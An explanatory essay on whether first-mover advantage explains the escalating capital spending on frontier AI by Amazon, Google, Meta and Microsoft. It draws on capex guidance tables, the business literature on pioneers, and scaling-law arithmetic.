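# First-Mover Advantage and the Escalation of Spending on Frontier AI

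## What AI companies are spending and the argument that explains it

First-mover advantage is what a firm gains by entering a market before its rivals, beyond what its size or the quality of its product would bring. The idea is part of a common explanation for why a few companies are spending so much on artificial intelligence. According to this explanation, whoever builds the best AI system first will keep the market, so no company can risk spending less than its rivals.

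Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their combined capital expenditure to be between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, which here mostly means data centers and the chips inside them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the figures from the four companies' quarterly reports and thinks the total will likely reach $1 trillion in 2027.

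### Who spends the money

Developers train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Cloud companies, which the trade press calls hyperscalers, build very large data centers and rent out the computing power, or "compute". Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell the processors, and other suppliers sell the memory used with them.

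Most of the large AI companies have more than one role. Google trains models, rents out data centers and designs its own AI chips. Meta builds data centers mainly for its own products, and in the third quarter of 2026 Meta (2026) announced what it calls its first frontier model. Cloud companies also own stakes in the developers they supply. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income in the second quarter, primarily from its investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

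A contract like that one appears in two sets of accounts. Microsoft records the chips it buys as capital expenditure, and Anthropic records the rent it pays to use them as a running cost. Adding the developers' computing bills to the cloud companies' capital expenditure therefore counts some chips twice. For the same reason, the published totals already include much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, although neither company's name appears in them.

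### What the money buys

Most of the spending goes on equipment that wears out or becomes outdated quickly. Google told investors in October that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for about six years. The other 35 percent went on data centers, with useful lives of seven to forty years. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its capital expenditure for the quarter on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and added 24 data centers (陆, *微软最新财报出炉*, 2026). A year earlier, the short-lived share was half (财联社, *微软，业绩全面超预期*, 2026).

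The mix of spending affects how an escalation could end. A firm that buys mostly chips has to replace them within a few years to keep its capacity, but it can also cut back faster than a firm that has committed to land and buildings.

Capital expenditure excludes running costs such as electricity and research staff's pay. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reports that Meta expects total expenses of $175–179 billion in 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, including legal settlements, and does not separate out AI research. It also includes depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment bought earlier, so adding it to capital expenditure would again count some purchases twice. Capital expenditure also excludes commitments to pay later. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in commitments to buy equipment, energy and other supplies, plus $152 billion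 in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun.

The same kinds of chips can carry out a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, or serve customers by running a finished model. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts in February that most of the year's capital expenditure would go to computing for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and to meeting demand from cloud customers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The split between these uses matters because the first-mover argument concerns spending to build a better model than a rival's. Companies would have reason to spend on serving customers who are already waiting even if there were no race, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was still describing "demand that exceeds supply" in late October (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

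### From 2023 to the October 2026 reports

The rise in spending is recent. A chart in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $154 billion in 2023, slightly less than in 2022, followed by $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and an estimated $777 billion in 2026. Annual growth therefore increases from about 56 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2025 and an estimated 87 percent in 2026. Vanguard, a fund manager, does not name the companies in the chart, but Fitzgerald's figures imply that the big four spent roughly $250 billion in 2024, which suggests that Vanguard's series covers much the same firms.

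The spending that the four companies told investors to expect, known as guidance, also rose during 2026. The table gives these forecasts in billions of dollars, alongside actual third-quarter spending. Fitzgerald estimated the January figure for Microsoft, whose financial year runs from July to June; the October figure is Microsoft's own for the calendar year.

| | Guidance for 2026, January | July | October | Spent in third quarter | Change from a year earlier |
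|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | +118% |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | +114% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | +80% |
| Microsoft | over 140 | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | +30% |
| Together | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210 | +84% |

Microsoft's spending grew far more slowly than the other three companies' in the third quarter, and it was the only one of the four to lower its guidance in October. Hood attributed the quarter's shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, so the shortfall is weak evidence that Microsoft wants to spend less.

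For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly", but the companies have not given figures. The trillion dollars for the four together is Fitzgerald's own projection, in which he assumes that nobody seriously slows the AI market down.

### Why the published totals differ

Other totals for the same years run from under $800 billion to over $1.5 trillion, mostly because forecasters count different companies. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the six largest hyperscalers. The market research firm TrendForce counts nine companies: the big four, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October forecast. The broadest estimate,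 from the research firm Dell'Oro, covers data centers worldwide and appears in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

| Companies covered | Source | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Fitzgerald | 720–740 | about 1,000 |
| Hyperscalers, not named | Vanguard | 777 | about 1,100 |
| Six largest hyperscalers | S&P Global Ratings | no figure | over 1,300 |
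| Nine American and Chinese firms | TrendForce, in EconoTimes | 957 | over 1,500 |
| All data centers worldwide | Dell'Oro, in IEEE ComSoc | over 1,000 | no figure |

Four of the nine companies are Chinese, but they account for a small share of the spending. TrendForce's total for 2026 stood at $886.7 billion in August, and the five North American firms made up nearly 90 percent of it, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). That leaves more than $90 billion for the Chinese firms combined, less than half of what Amazon alone plans to spend.

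Definitions explain some of the remaining difference. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase, and companies and analysts differ on whether to include it in capital expenditure. Meta includes its principal payments on such leases. Amazon's $220 billion is a cash figure, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes leases. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data firm FactSet of nearly $800 billion for 2026, including finance leases and customers' prepayments. The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to its other businesses, which include warehouses and a delivery network.

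The forecasts are somewhat suspect, mostly because they have been too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied growth of about 24 percent for 2026. By May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised the rate from 61 to 79 percent, and by October it was 106 percent. (Growth rates are safer to compare than totals because TrendForce added ByteDance to its list during this period.) Its forecast for growth in 2027 has already risen from 50 to 60 percent. The next error may not be in the same direction, and the consensus in Vanguard's chart is roughly flat after 2027.

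AI companies are certainly getting more computing power as they spend more, but doubling their spending probably buys less than twice as much. TrendForce expects the number of AI servers shipped to rise by only 32 percent in 2026. That understates the growth in computing power, because buyers increasingly want whole racks of linked processors, which hold far more than an ordinary server. But prices have risen too. TrendForce estimates that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft, as of May, planned to spend. Gartner (2026) forecasts that the world's chip revenue will nearly double this year to $1.6 trillion, including $837 billion from memory, which is in short supply. Dell, which makes servers, says its AI server revenue doubled mainly because it sold more machines, with higher prices a smaller factor. Total spending figures alone don't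 show how much of the increase comes from firms bidding up chip prices and how much from firms installing more chips.

### The argument in five premises

The common explanation for all this spending goes by quickly in conversation, and it is easier to assess in pieces.

1. Being first brings an advantage that lasts.
2. Spending more makes a firm likelier to be first.
3. One firm's spending raises what its rivals gain by spending.
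4. So spending climbs even among firms that would prefer less.
5. The climb feeds itself.

Premise 1 depends on how long the advantage lasts. Suppose an extra $50 billion gives a developer better models than its rivals, and that this lead brings in an extra $20 billion of profit a year. The investment returns $100 billion if rivals need five years to catch up, but only $10 billion, a loss of $40 billion, if they need six months. The word "first" is also ambiguous. It can mean first to sell a product, first to reach some capability, or just ahead at the moment, and a firm could be first in one of these ways without being first in the others.

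Premise 2 requires that a firm already spending $200 billion would noticeably improve its chances by spending $220 billion. This could be false if progress were limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas, or if the extra money went to serving existing customers.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the least obvious. When a rival raises its budget, a firm might do best to raise its own because the race is close and a little more could decide it, or to cut its losses because the rival is now out of reach. Economists call a firm's best choice, given what its rivals do, its best reply. Premise 3 says that the best reply to more spending is more spending. This is separate from the size of the prize, since a very large prize gives every firm a reason to spend heavily even if they all ignore each other.

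Premise 4 is meant to follow from the first three, but it does so only if the firms cannot agree to hold back together and a firm that held back alone would lose more by falling behind than it saved. The phrase "would prefer less" also covers both firms that would like to keep their cash and firms that think the technology is developing too fast to be safe. These two kinds of firm may respond quite differently to the same pressure.

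Four large companies have all raised their budgets steeply in the same two years. This fits the argument that each is responding to the others' spending. But they would also have done this if each had seen the same surge in demand from its own customers, so total spending cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Two meanings of "self-reinforcing"

The discussion most often goes wrong at premise 5, because people who call the AI race "self-reinforcing" can mean either that being ahead helps a company get further ahead or that spending causes more spending. Each can happen without the other, as two hypothetical cases show.

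A lead is self-reinforcing when being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. For example, two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each spend $10 billion a year, and Alder's model is six months ahead. More people use Alder's model because it is better, and Alder learns from their use how to improve the next one faster. Its lead grows to nine months after one year and over thirteen months after two, while total spending stays at $20 billion a year.

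Spending is self-reinforcing when each firm's increase leads the other to spend more. If the two firms start level, with budgets of $10 billion, and each spends 50% more every year than the other did the year before, both budgets rise to $15 billion, then $22.5 billion, and nearly $34 billion in the fourth year. Together the firms are then spending more than three times what they spent at the start, and neither is ahead.

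Spending can also cause more spending without growing indefinitely. Suppose Alder and Birch are back at $10 billion a year each, and each answers any increase by the other with an increase half as large. Alder finds a new investor and adds $4 billion a year to its budget. Birch adds $2 billion in reply, Alder adds another $1 billion, and the additions keep shrinking until the two firms' combined spending settles at $28 billion a year. Premises 3 and 4 could both hold in such a case, but Premise 5 would be false because the increases stop by themselves. Whether real spending behaves like this or like the runaway case depends on how strongly each firm reacts to the other, and a few years of steep growth are consistent with both.

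The two meanings require different evidence. A self-reinforcing lead would show up as a widening gap between the best developer's models and the next best. Testing for self-reinforcing spending means measuring how each firm's budget responds to its rivals' budgets, after controlling for customer demand and chip prices. A doubling of capital expenditure therefore doesn't show that anyone's lead is growing. Nor would a shrinking gap between the best models mean that spending was about to slow, since an extra dollar may look most worth spending when the race is close.

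## What being first can secure

Business researchers were debating whether being first brings a lasting advantage long before the AI industry existed. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularized the term "first-mover advantage" and then became the idea's best-known skeptics. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they regard profit as the most meaningful form of the advantage, although most studies measure market share, which is easier to determine.

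A firm's first-mover advantage is V(early) − V(late), where V(early) is what it earns by entering first and V(late) is what it would have earned by entering, say, two years later. This difference can be negative. Nobody can observe V(late) for a firm that went first, so most studies compare pioneers with other firms instead. That comparison mixes the effect of timing with every other difference between the firms. For example, a company with unusually good engineers may arrive first and do well, but it might have done just as well arriving third.

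People often credit early entry with low costs or a better product when these have other causes. A company with a billion users can spread the cost of training a model over all of them whether it entered first or fifth, so its low cost per user comes from its size, though early entry contributes indirectly if it helped the company grow that large. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released its first chatbot after OpenAI did, so early entry can't explain its lead in quality.

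A firm can also enter a market first and gain nothing lasting. Golder and Tellis (1993) report in *Pioneer Advantage* that MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, six years before IBM entered the market and went on to lead it.

### Where an advantage can come from

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery traced the benefit of being first to three sources: technological leadership, taking scarce assets before others can, and customers' switching costs. Ten years later they added network effects as a fourth. They are suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming one of these mechanisms.

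Technological leadership means the pioneer can make something its rivals can't yet. It may hold patents or keep its methods secret. It may also have lower costs because it has more experience, an effect known as the learning curve. All of this depends on the knowledge staying inside the firm, and it usually gets out. In studies by Edwin Mansfield that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what it had cost the pioneer, and had duplicated 60 percent of such innovations within four years.

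Whether a technological lead discourages rivals depends on whether they can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows in an economic model that a very small head start can be enough to make a follower give up if it can never jump ahead. But if research has several stages and the follower can pull ahead at a later one, it has reason to keep competing.

Scarce assets include raw materials, good locations and a place in buyers' minds, such as being the brand people think of first. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) calls this source of advantage appealing in theory but says it "seldom confers a large advantage in practice".

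Switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting over. A company may have trained its staff on the pioneer's product or bought software that works only with that product, so a later entrant has to offer enough to cover the cost of moving.

### What followers gain by waiting

The 1988 article also lists disadvantages of going first, which are advantages for later entrants. They free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. They can enter with a new technology that makes the pioneer's obsolete. The pioneer may be slow to respond because it has money tied up in old equipment or fears taking sales from its own products.

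Competitors can free-ride heavily in AI, since a released model shows everyone what is possible even when its developer keeps the method secret. They may also free-ride on safety research. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies spend too little on this research, partly because so much of the benefit goes to competitors who didn't pay for it.

Fast technical progress is particularly bad for pioneers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examined 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use better technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared more about quality than variety. Mobile telephony is a closer parallel to AI because its technology also arrives in generations. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes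 a 2016 study of European operators, which found that 2G pioneers lost their advantage in market share and profit once 3G arrived.

These findings apply closely to frontier models, because most buyers want a more capable model and each generation gives rivals another chance to build one. Still, a firm can be first in successive generations. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung did this in memory chips by reinvesting the high profits from the start of each generation in the next one.

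### Counting the pioneers that failed

Until the early 1990s, the evidence seemed to favor pioneers strongly. Studies found that they held about 30 percent of their markets on average, and almost half of the pioneers in the most widely used database were market leaders. Golder and Tellis noticed that the main databases included only firms that had survived. The databases also relied on one person in each firm to say whether it had been a pioneer, and 52 percent of the firms in the biggest database were reported as pioneers.

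Golder and Tellis looked for the missing failures in accounts written at the time. They used 450 articles and 125 books to identify the first firm to sell in each of 50 product categories, and they had enough information on 36 of these to calculate failure rates and market shares. They also identified each category's "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly. The table gives their results in percent.

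| | Pioneers, all 36 categories | Pioneers, 16 postwar categories | Early leaders, all 36 | Early leaders, 16 postwar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47 | 44 | 8 | 6 |
| Average market share | 10 | 7 | 28 | 20 |
| Still the market leader | 11 | 6 | 53 | 44 |

The pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19 percent. Counting the failed pioneers as zero lowers the average to 10 percent, so the omission of failed firms explains about half of the gap between Golder and Tellis's result and the older figure of 30 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to firms that had wrongly described themselves as pioneers. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in the postwar categories.

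Lieberman and Montgomery object to how Golder and Tellis defined some of the markets. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines, behind 3M, whereas Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Changing that one case would raise the share of pioneers still leading from 11 percent to only 14 percent. But similar questions arise in other categories, and there is no neutral way to settle them. Golder and Tellis point out that if researchers may define markets as narrowly as they like, they can classify every leader as the pioneer of some market.

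The comparison with early leaders suggests that the firm ahead when a market takes off has a good chance of staying ahead. It doesn't show that waiting is safer than going first, because early leaders have by definition already beaten everyone else during the growth phase, and the table leaves out followers that never led. Golder and Tellis think early leaders did well because they saw the opportunity and committed large resources to it, which supports spending heavily more than it supports arriving first.

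Market share also makes pioneers look more successful than they are, because a firm alone in its market has all of it, however little money it makes. When Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon reviewed the research in 1997, they found that studies using market share were far more likely to report an advantage, and the advantage disappeared once they excluded those studies and some other questionable designs. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers earned higher profits for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Other studies are more favorable to pioneers. Among money market funds, which are very easy to imitate, first movers averaged 29.2 percent of the market and second movers 19.2 percent. Lieberman himself now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well" (quoted in UCLA Anderson Review).

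Most of this evidence comes from consumer products, and 12 years is a long time in AI. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that first movers win automatically, but it is less useful for judging a market where one of the four sources of first-mover advantage is very strong. Of the four, AI companies are spending most on scarce assets.

### Buying chips, power and people before rivals

AI companies are buying years ahead. Examples include Google's purchase commitments and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, which runs to 2033. Such contracts might shut a rival out, make it pay more, or just raise the price for everyone, including the firm that signed first.

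Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units of computing capacity next year at $1 billion each, and two developers, Alder and Birch, each want 60. If the factories can't expand in time and Alder signs for its 60 units first, Birch can get at most 40, a third less than it wanted, no matter how much it offers to pay.

Now suppose that suppliers could make another 20 units at a cost of $1.5 billion each. Each developer can then have its 60 units, but any unit not already under contract sells for $1.5 billion. If Alder signed early at the old price, it pays $60 billion and Birch pays $90 billion. Birch can still build its model, but at a serious cost disadvantage.

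If the suppliers also foresee the shortage, they'll ask Alder for $1.5 billion a unit from the start. Each developer then pays $90 billion, and neither gains on the other. Together they spend $180 billion on capacity that would have cost $120 billion at the old price. The extra $60 billion covers the cost of the extra production, and the suppliers keep the rest. Buying early creates a cost advantage only if the buyer foresees the shortage better than the seller, or if the seller accepts a lower price in exchange for a guaranteed sale.

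A firm may be willing to pay extra to keep a rival out. If Alder would earn $10 billion a year alone and $3 billion with Birch in the market, then keeping Birch out is worth $7 billion a year to Alder, while getting in is worth only $3 billion to Birch, so Alder can outbid Birch. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. It weakens when there are several strong rivals, as in AI, because Alder would have to keep all of them out to earn the $10 billion, and excluding only one would help the others as much as it helped Alder.

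To exclude rivals, an early buyer must also keep what it has bought. Cloud companies buy a large share of the world's AI chips, but they buy them to rent out, often to developers that compete with their partners. Microsoft, for example, holds a stake in OpenAI but has also rented computing to Anthropic. When a cloud company buys chips for this purpose, other cloud companies can't buy them, but other developers can still rent them.

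The inputs differ in how well an early buyer can hold on to them.

A stock of chips quickly becomes less competitive as newer processors arrive. Buyers compete again for each new generation, so an early buyer keeps its advantage only if its contracts also cover future generations.

Memory chips are probably the input that a first mover could most easily keep from rivals in the short run, because they are already scarce and new factories take years to build. So far, though, the visible effect has been higher prices for all the large buyers.

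An early lead in land and power lasts longer, because two companies can't use the same site or grid connection. But a rival that loses one site can look for another, in a different region or country if necessary. Losing a place with cheap power and a quick connection may delay the rival by a year or two without keeping it out of the industry.

Researchers are the hardest to secure. A company can reserve computing until 2033, but it can't stop employees from resigning, and they take what they have learned to their next job. Lieberman and Montgomery list the movement of workers among the ways a pioneer's knowledge reaches its followers. Golder and Tellis cite a theoretical paper in which the late entrant gets more productive workers than the pioneer does. Bidding for researchers may slow a particular rival for a while, but it is more certain to raise researchers' pay.

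Long contracts also carry a risk for the buyer, because a contract like Anthropic's requires payment even for unused computing. If prices fall or a better kind of chip appears, a firm that waited can buy more for the same money, while the early buyer still pays for the old equipment. Such a contract creates the inertia that Lieberman and Montgomery warned about.

### Google, ChatGPT and xAI

Google, the usual example of a technology company that nobody can dislodge, was a follower. It launched its search engine in 1998, about four years after the first popular ones, which is close to the five-year gap that Golder and Tellis found between postwar pioneers and early leaders. Its position in search therefore can't come from having entered first. As with Xerox, the claim changes from "the first to enter wins" to "the first to get it right wins" if Google counts as first because it was the first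 with a much better way of ranking pages.

Google did later make heavy use of a scarce asset, the limited number of default positions for search engines. It paid Apple and other companies to make it the default on their devices, and in August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had broken the law by using such contracts to protect its monopoly. Google got these positions because it could offer more money than its rivals, years after the search pioneers had declined.

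ChatGPT is a harder case. Chatbots were decades old when it came out in November 2022, and other companies were already selling text written by language models, but OpenAI was first to reach a mass audience. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users after a year and a billion by the end of July 2026 (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*). OpenAI had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*), and 문 blames competition from Google and Anthropic for the delay. Growth has since picked up, and Big Technology (2026) put the figure at 1.2 billion by early November.

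ChatGPT's share of the market has fallen even as its audience has grown. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower for the end of May:

| | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 245 million | 10.3% |

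Each assistant's share appears to be its number of users divided by the sum of those numbers for all assistants, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice in the total. Some of the decline in ChatGPT's share may come from people adding a second assistant, which hurts OpenAI less than losing those users would.

OpenAI's finances look worse than its audience figures. 爱范儿, relaying reports in the *Financial Times* and *The Information*, writes that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue and that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80 percent more than it forecast in January. OpenAI had also cut a planned fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and still hadn't raised all of it. A large audience with disappointing profits is roughly what one would expect of a pioneer from the older studies. But OpenAI is also spending heavily on future models, which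 would depress its cash flow whether or not it had been first.

It is too early to say whether ChatGPT's head start will last. The postwar pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample led their markets for a median of five years, and ChatGPT has just turned four, so it would be no surprise for it to be the largest assistant today even without a lasting advantage. The forecast also depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a pioneer or an early leader. When Golder and Tellis did their study, only 6 percent of the postwar pioneers were still leading, against 44 percent of the early leaders. ChatGPT could reasonably be called either, and I wouldn't put much weight on percentages from 16 categories that include light beer and disposable diapers.

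xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a test of whether earlier entrants had locked up the inputs. It started in 2023, when ChatGPT already had its mass audience, and by its own account it took 122 days in 2024 to build a data center in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Its rivals' earlier purchases didn't prevent that. Fortune (2026) reported in February that xAI's assistant, Grok, had gone from 1.6 to 15.2 percent of the app market in a year. The second figure is hard to square with Sensor Tower's, which leave less than 16 percent for all the assistants outside the top three put together, so the two sources probably measure different things.

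Grok also had help growing that most late entrants would lack, since Musk already owned the social network X and could put Grok in front of its users. And xAI built its first large data center before the memory shortage of 2026, so its success in getting chips then is only weak evidence that a newcomer with the same money could get them now.

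## Returns to scale in computing power

Buying chips before rivals do is worth the money only if having more of them leads to better or cheaper products. "Returns to scale" in AI can mean any of three claims. The engineering claim is that training with more compute produces a better model. The cost claim is that a developer with more customers spends less on each of them. The demand claim is that a model only slightly better than its rivals brings in much more money. Premise 2, that spending more makes a firm more likely to be first, depends on the engineering claim. The cost and demand claims matter more for how much a lead is worth and how many developers the market can support.

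### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how the loss falls as a developer uses more compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

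L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss. The N term is high when the model is too small, and the D term is high when it is trained on too little text.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer must divide its compute between a bigger model and more text. With the best split, both reducible terms shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154, which is −(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28). Ten times the compute therefore leaves 10^−0.154, or about 70 percent, of the reducible loss. The table gives other cases.

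| Training compute | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.5% |
| 2 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 51% |

These returns diminish steeply. The first tenfold increase removes 30 percent of the original reducible loss, and the second, which costs ten times as much, removes only another 21 percent. The top row applies to a firm deciding whether to spend $220 billion instead of $200 billion. Even if the extra 10 percent went entirely into training, the model's reducible loss would fall by only about 1.5 percent. That might still decide a very close race, but a rival could easily make up the difference with a better method.

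Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, used a better method to beat an earlier model, Gopher, on a large range of tests with the same compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much training text. The formula gives it about 19 percent less reducible loss than Gopher. A developer that always used the best split between parameters and training text would need about four times the compute to get the same improvement.

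The exact exponents are less certain than the general pattern. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questions the paper's estimates and confidence intervals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results barely change even though the paper's descriptions of its model sizes differ by up to 15.2 percent. The 30 percent figure is best read as "about a third". It also describes prediction error, which is a poor guide to what customers will pay for.

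### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe closely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the recipe gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the finished model. A developer with many customers may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text than the recipe recommends. That model costs more to train than an equally good one of the recommended size, but less to run.

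Developers have also added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and its parameters are adjusted using rewards for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Developers could afford such a jump because the stage started small. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on the initial training. Ten times that amount would equal about 38 percent of the compute for initial training, but a hundred times would equal 375 percent. Some of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore have come from an increase that developers can't repeat without spending much more.

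Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure what reinforcement learning returns. The share of problems that a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the model's starting score, A is the ceiling, C is compute, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R0 is 20 percent, A is 60 percent, and B is 1. The model then scores 40 percent at Cmid, about 56 percent at ten times Cmid, and just under 60 percent at a hundred times Cmid.

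The ceiling depends on the training method. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent, a gain that no amount of extra compute would have produced with the old method. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones. But when Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, the second half closely matched the forecast. A developer that can predict its returns this well takes less risk when it pays for a large run.

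*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most training runs with limited compute end before they reach the flat top of the S-curve. Over the range tested, a simpler rule fits about as well, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so each equal gain costs twice as much as the last. This is consistent with the S-curve, whose middle is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, and a developer considering a tenfold increase would be well outside that range.

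A finished model can also use more compute while it answers, by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the effect in October with version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, which cost $10.04. That is a large gain, and 58 was the best score of any model. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, about an eighth of the cost of Opus 5.5 at its highest setting.

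Scaling up reasoning gives large firms less of an advantage than scaling up training does. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, but pays for reasoning with every task. A large firm can't spread the cost of reasoning over more customers, and a small firm can charge for it as it goes. Having more chips still helps if capacity is scarce, because a developer that runs short must limit how long its models reason or turn customers away.

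### What a frontier model costs

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that Google spent $130 million on compute to train its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. They also cite a study that found spending on compute for frontier systems had grown by a factor of 3.09 a year. Extending that trend from Gemini Ultra gives $3.8 billion for a model trained in 2026.

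Meta's executives give a much higher figure. They put the cost of making a frontier model at tens of billions of dollars, as 刘 (2026), in *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？*, reports. A computing cluster that draws a gigawatt of power costs $50–60 billion up front, by their account, and about $15 billion a year to operate. (The two amounts may overlap. Spreading $55 billion over six years already comes to about $9 billion a year.)

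Much of the gap between $3.8 billion and tens of billions probably comes from what each figure includes. Korinek and Vipra point out that the usual estimates cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Meta's figure may include those, as well as researchers' pay and equipment that will also train later models and serve customers, so comparing it with Gemini Ultra's $130 million does not show that costs have grown more than a hundredfold in three years. Still, on either basis, the cost of entry for a new developer has risen from an amount that a well-funded startup could raise in one round to one that very few organizations can pay.

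### Spreading the cost over more sales

Suppose a developer, Alder, spends $10 billion a year on research and training. If its yearly sales are $20 billion, that spending comes to 50 cents per dollar of sales. If its sales are $80 billion, it comes to 12.5 cents. These economies of scale come from dividing a fixed cost among more customers, so they would exist even if extra compute did not improve the models.

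Economies of scale can let a large firm drive out a small one. Suppose Alder sells $80 billion a year and its rival Birch sells $20 billion. Both spend $10 billion a year on research and training, and serving customers costs each of them 40 cents per dollar of sales at current prices. Alder earns a profit of $38 billion and Birch $2 billion. If Alder cuts its prices by 15 percent, Birch matches the cut, and neither sells any more than before, Birch loses $1 billion a year while Alder still earns $26 billion. But the cut reduces Alder's profit by $12 billion a year, so it makes sense only if Birch leaves the market fairly soon and nobody replaces it.

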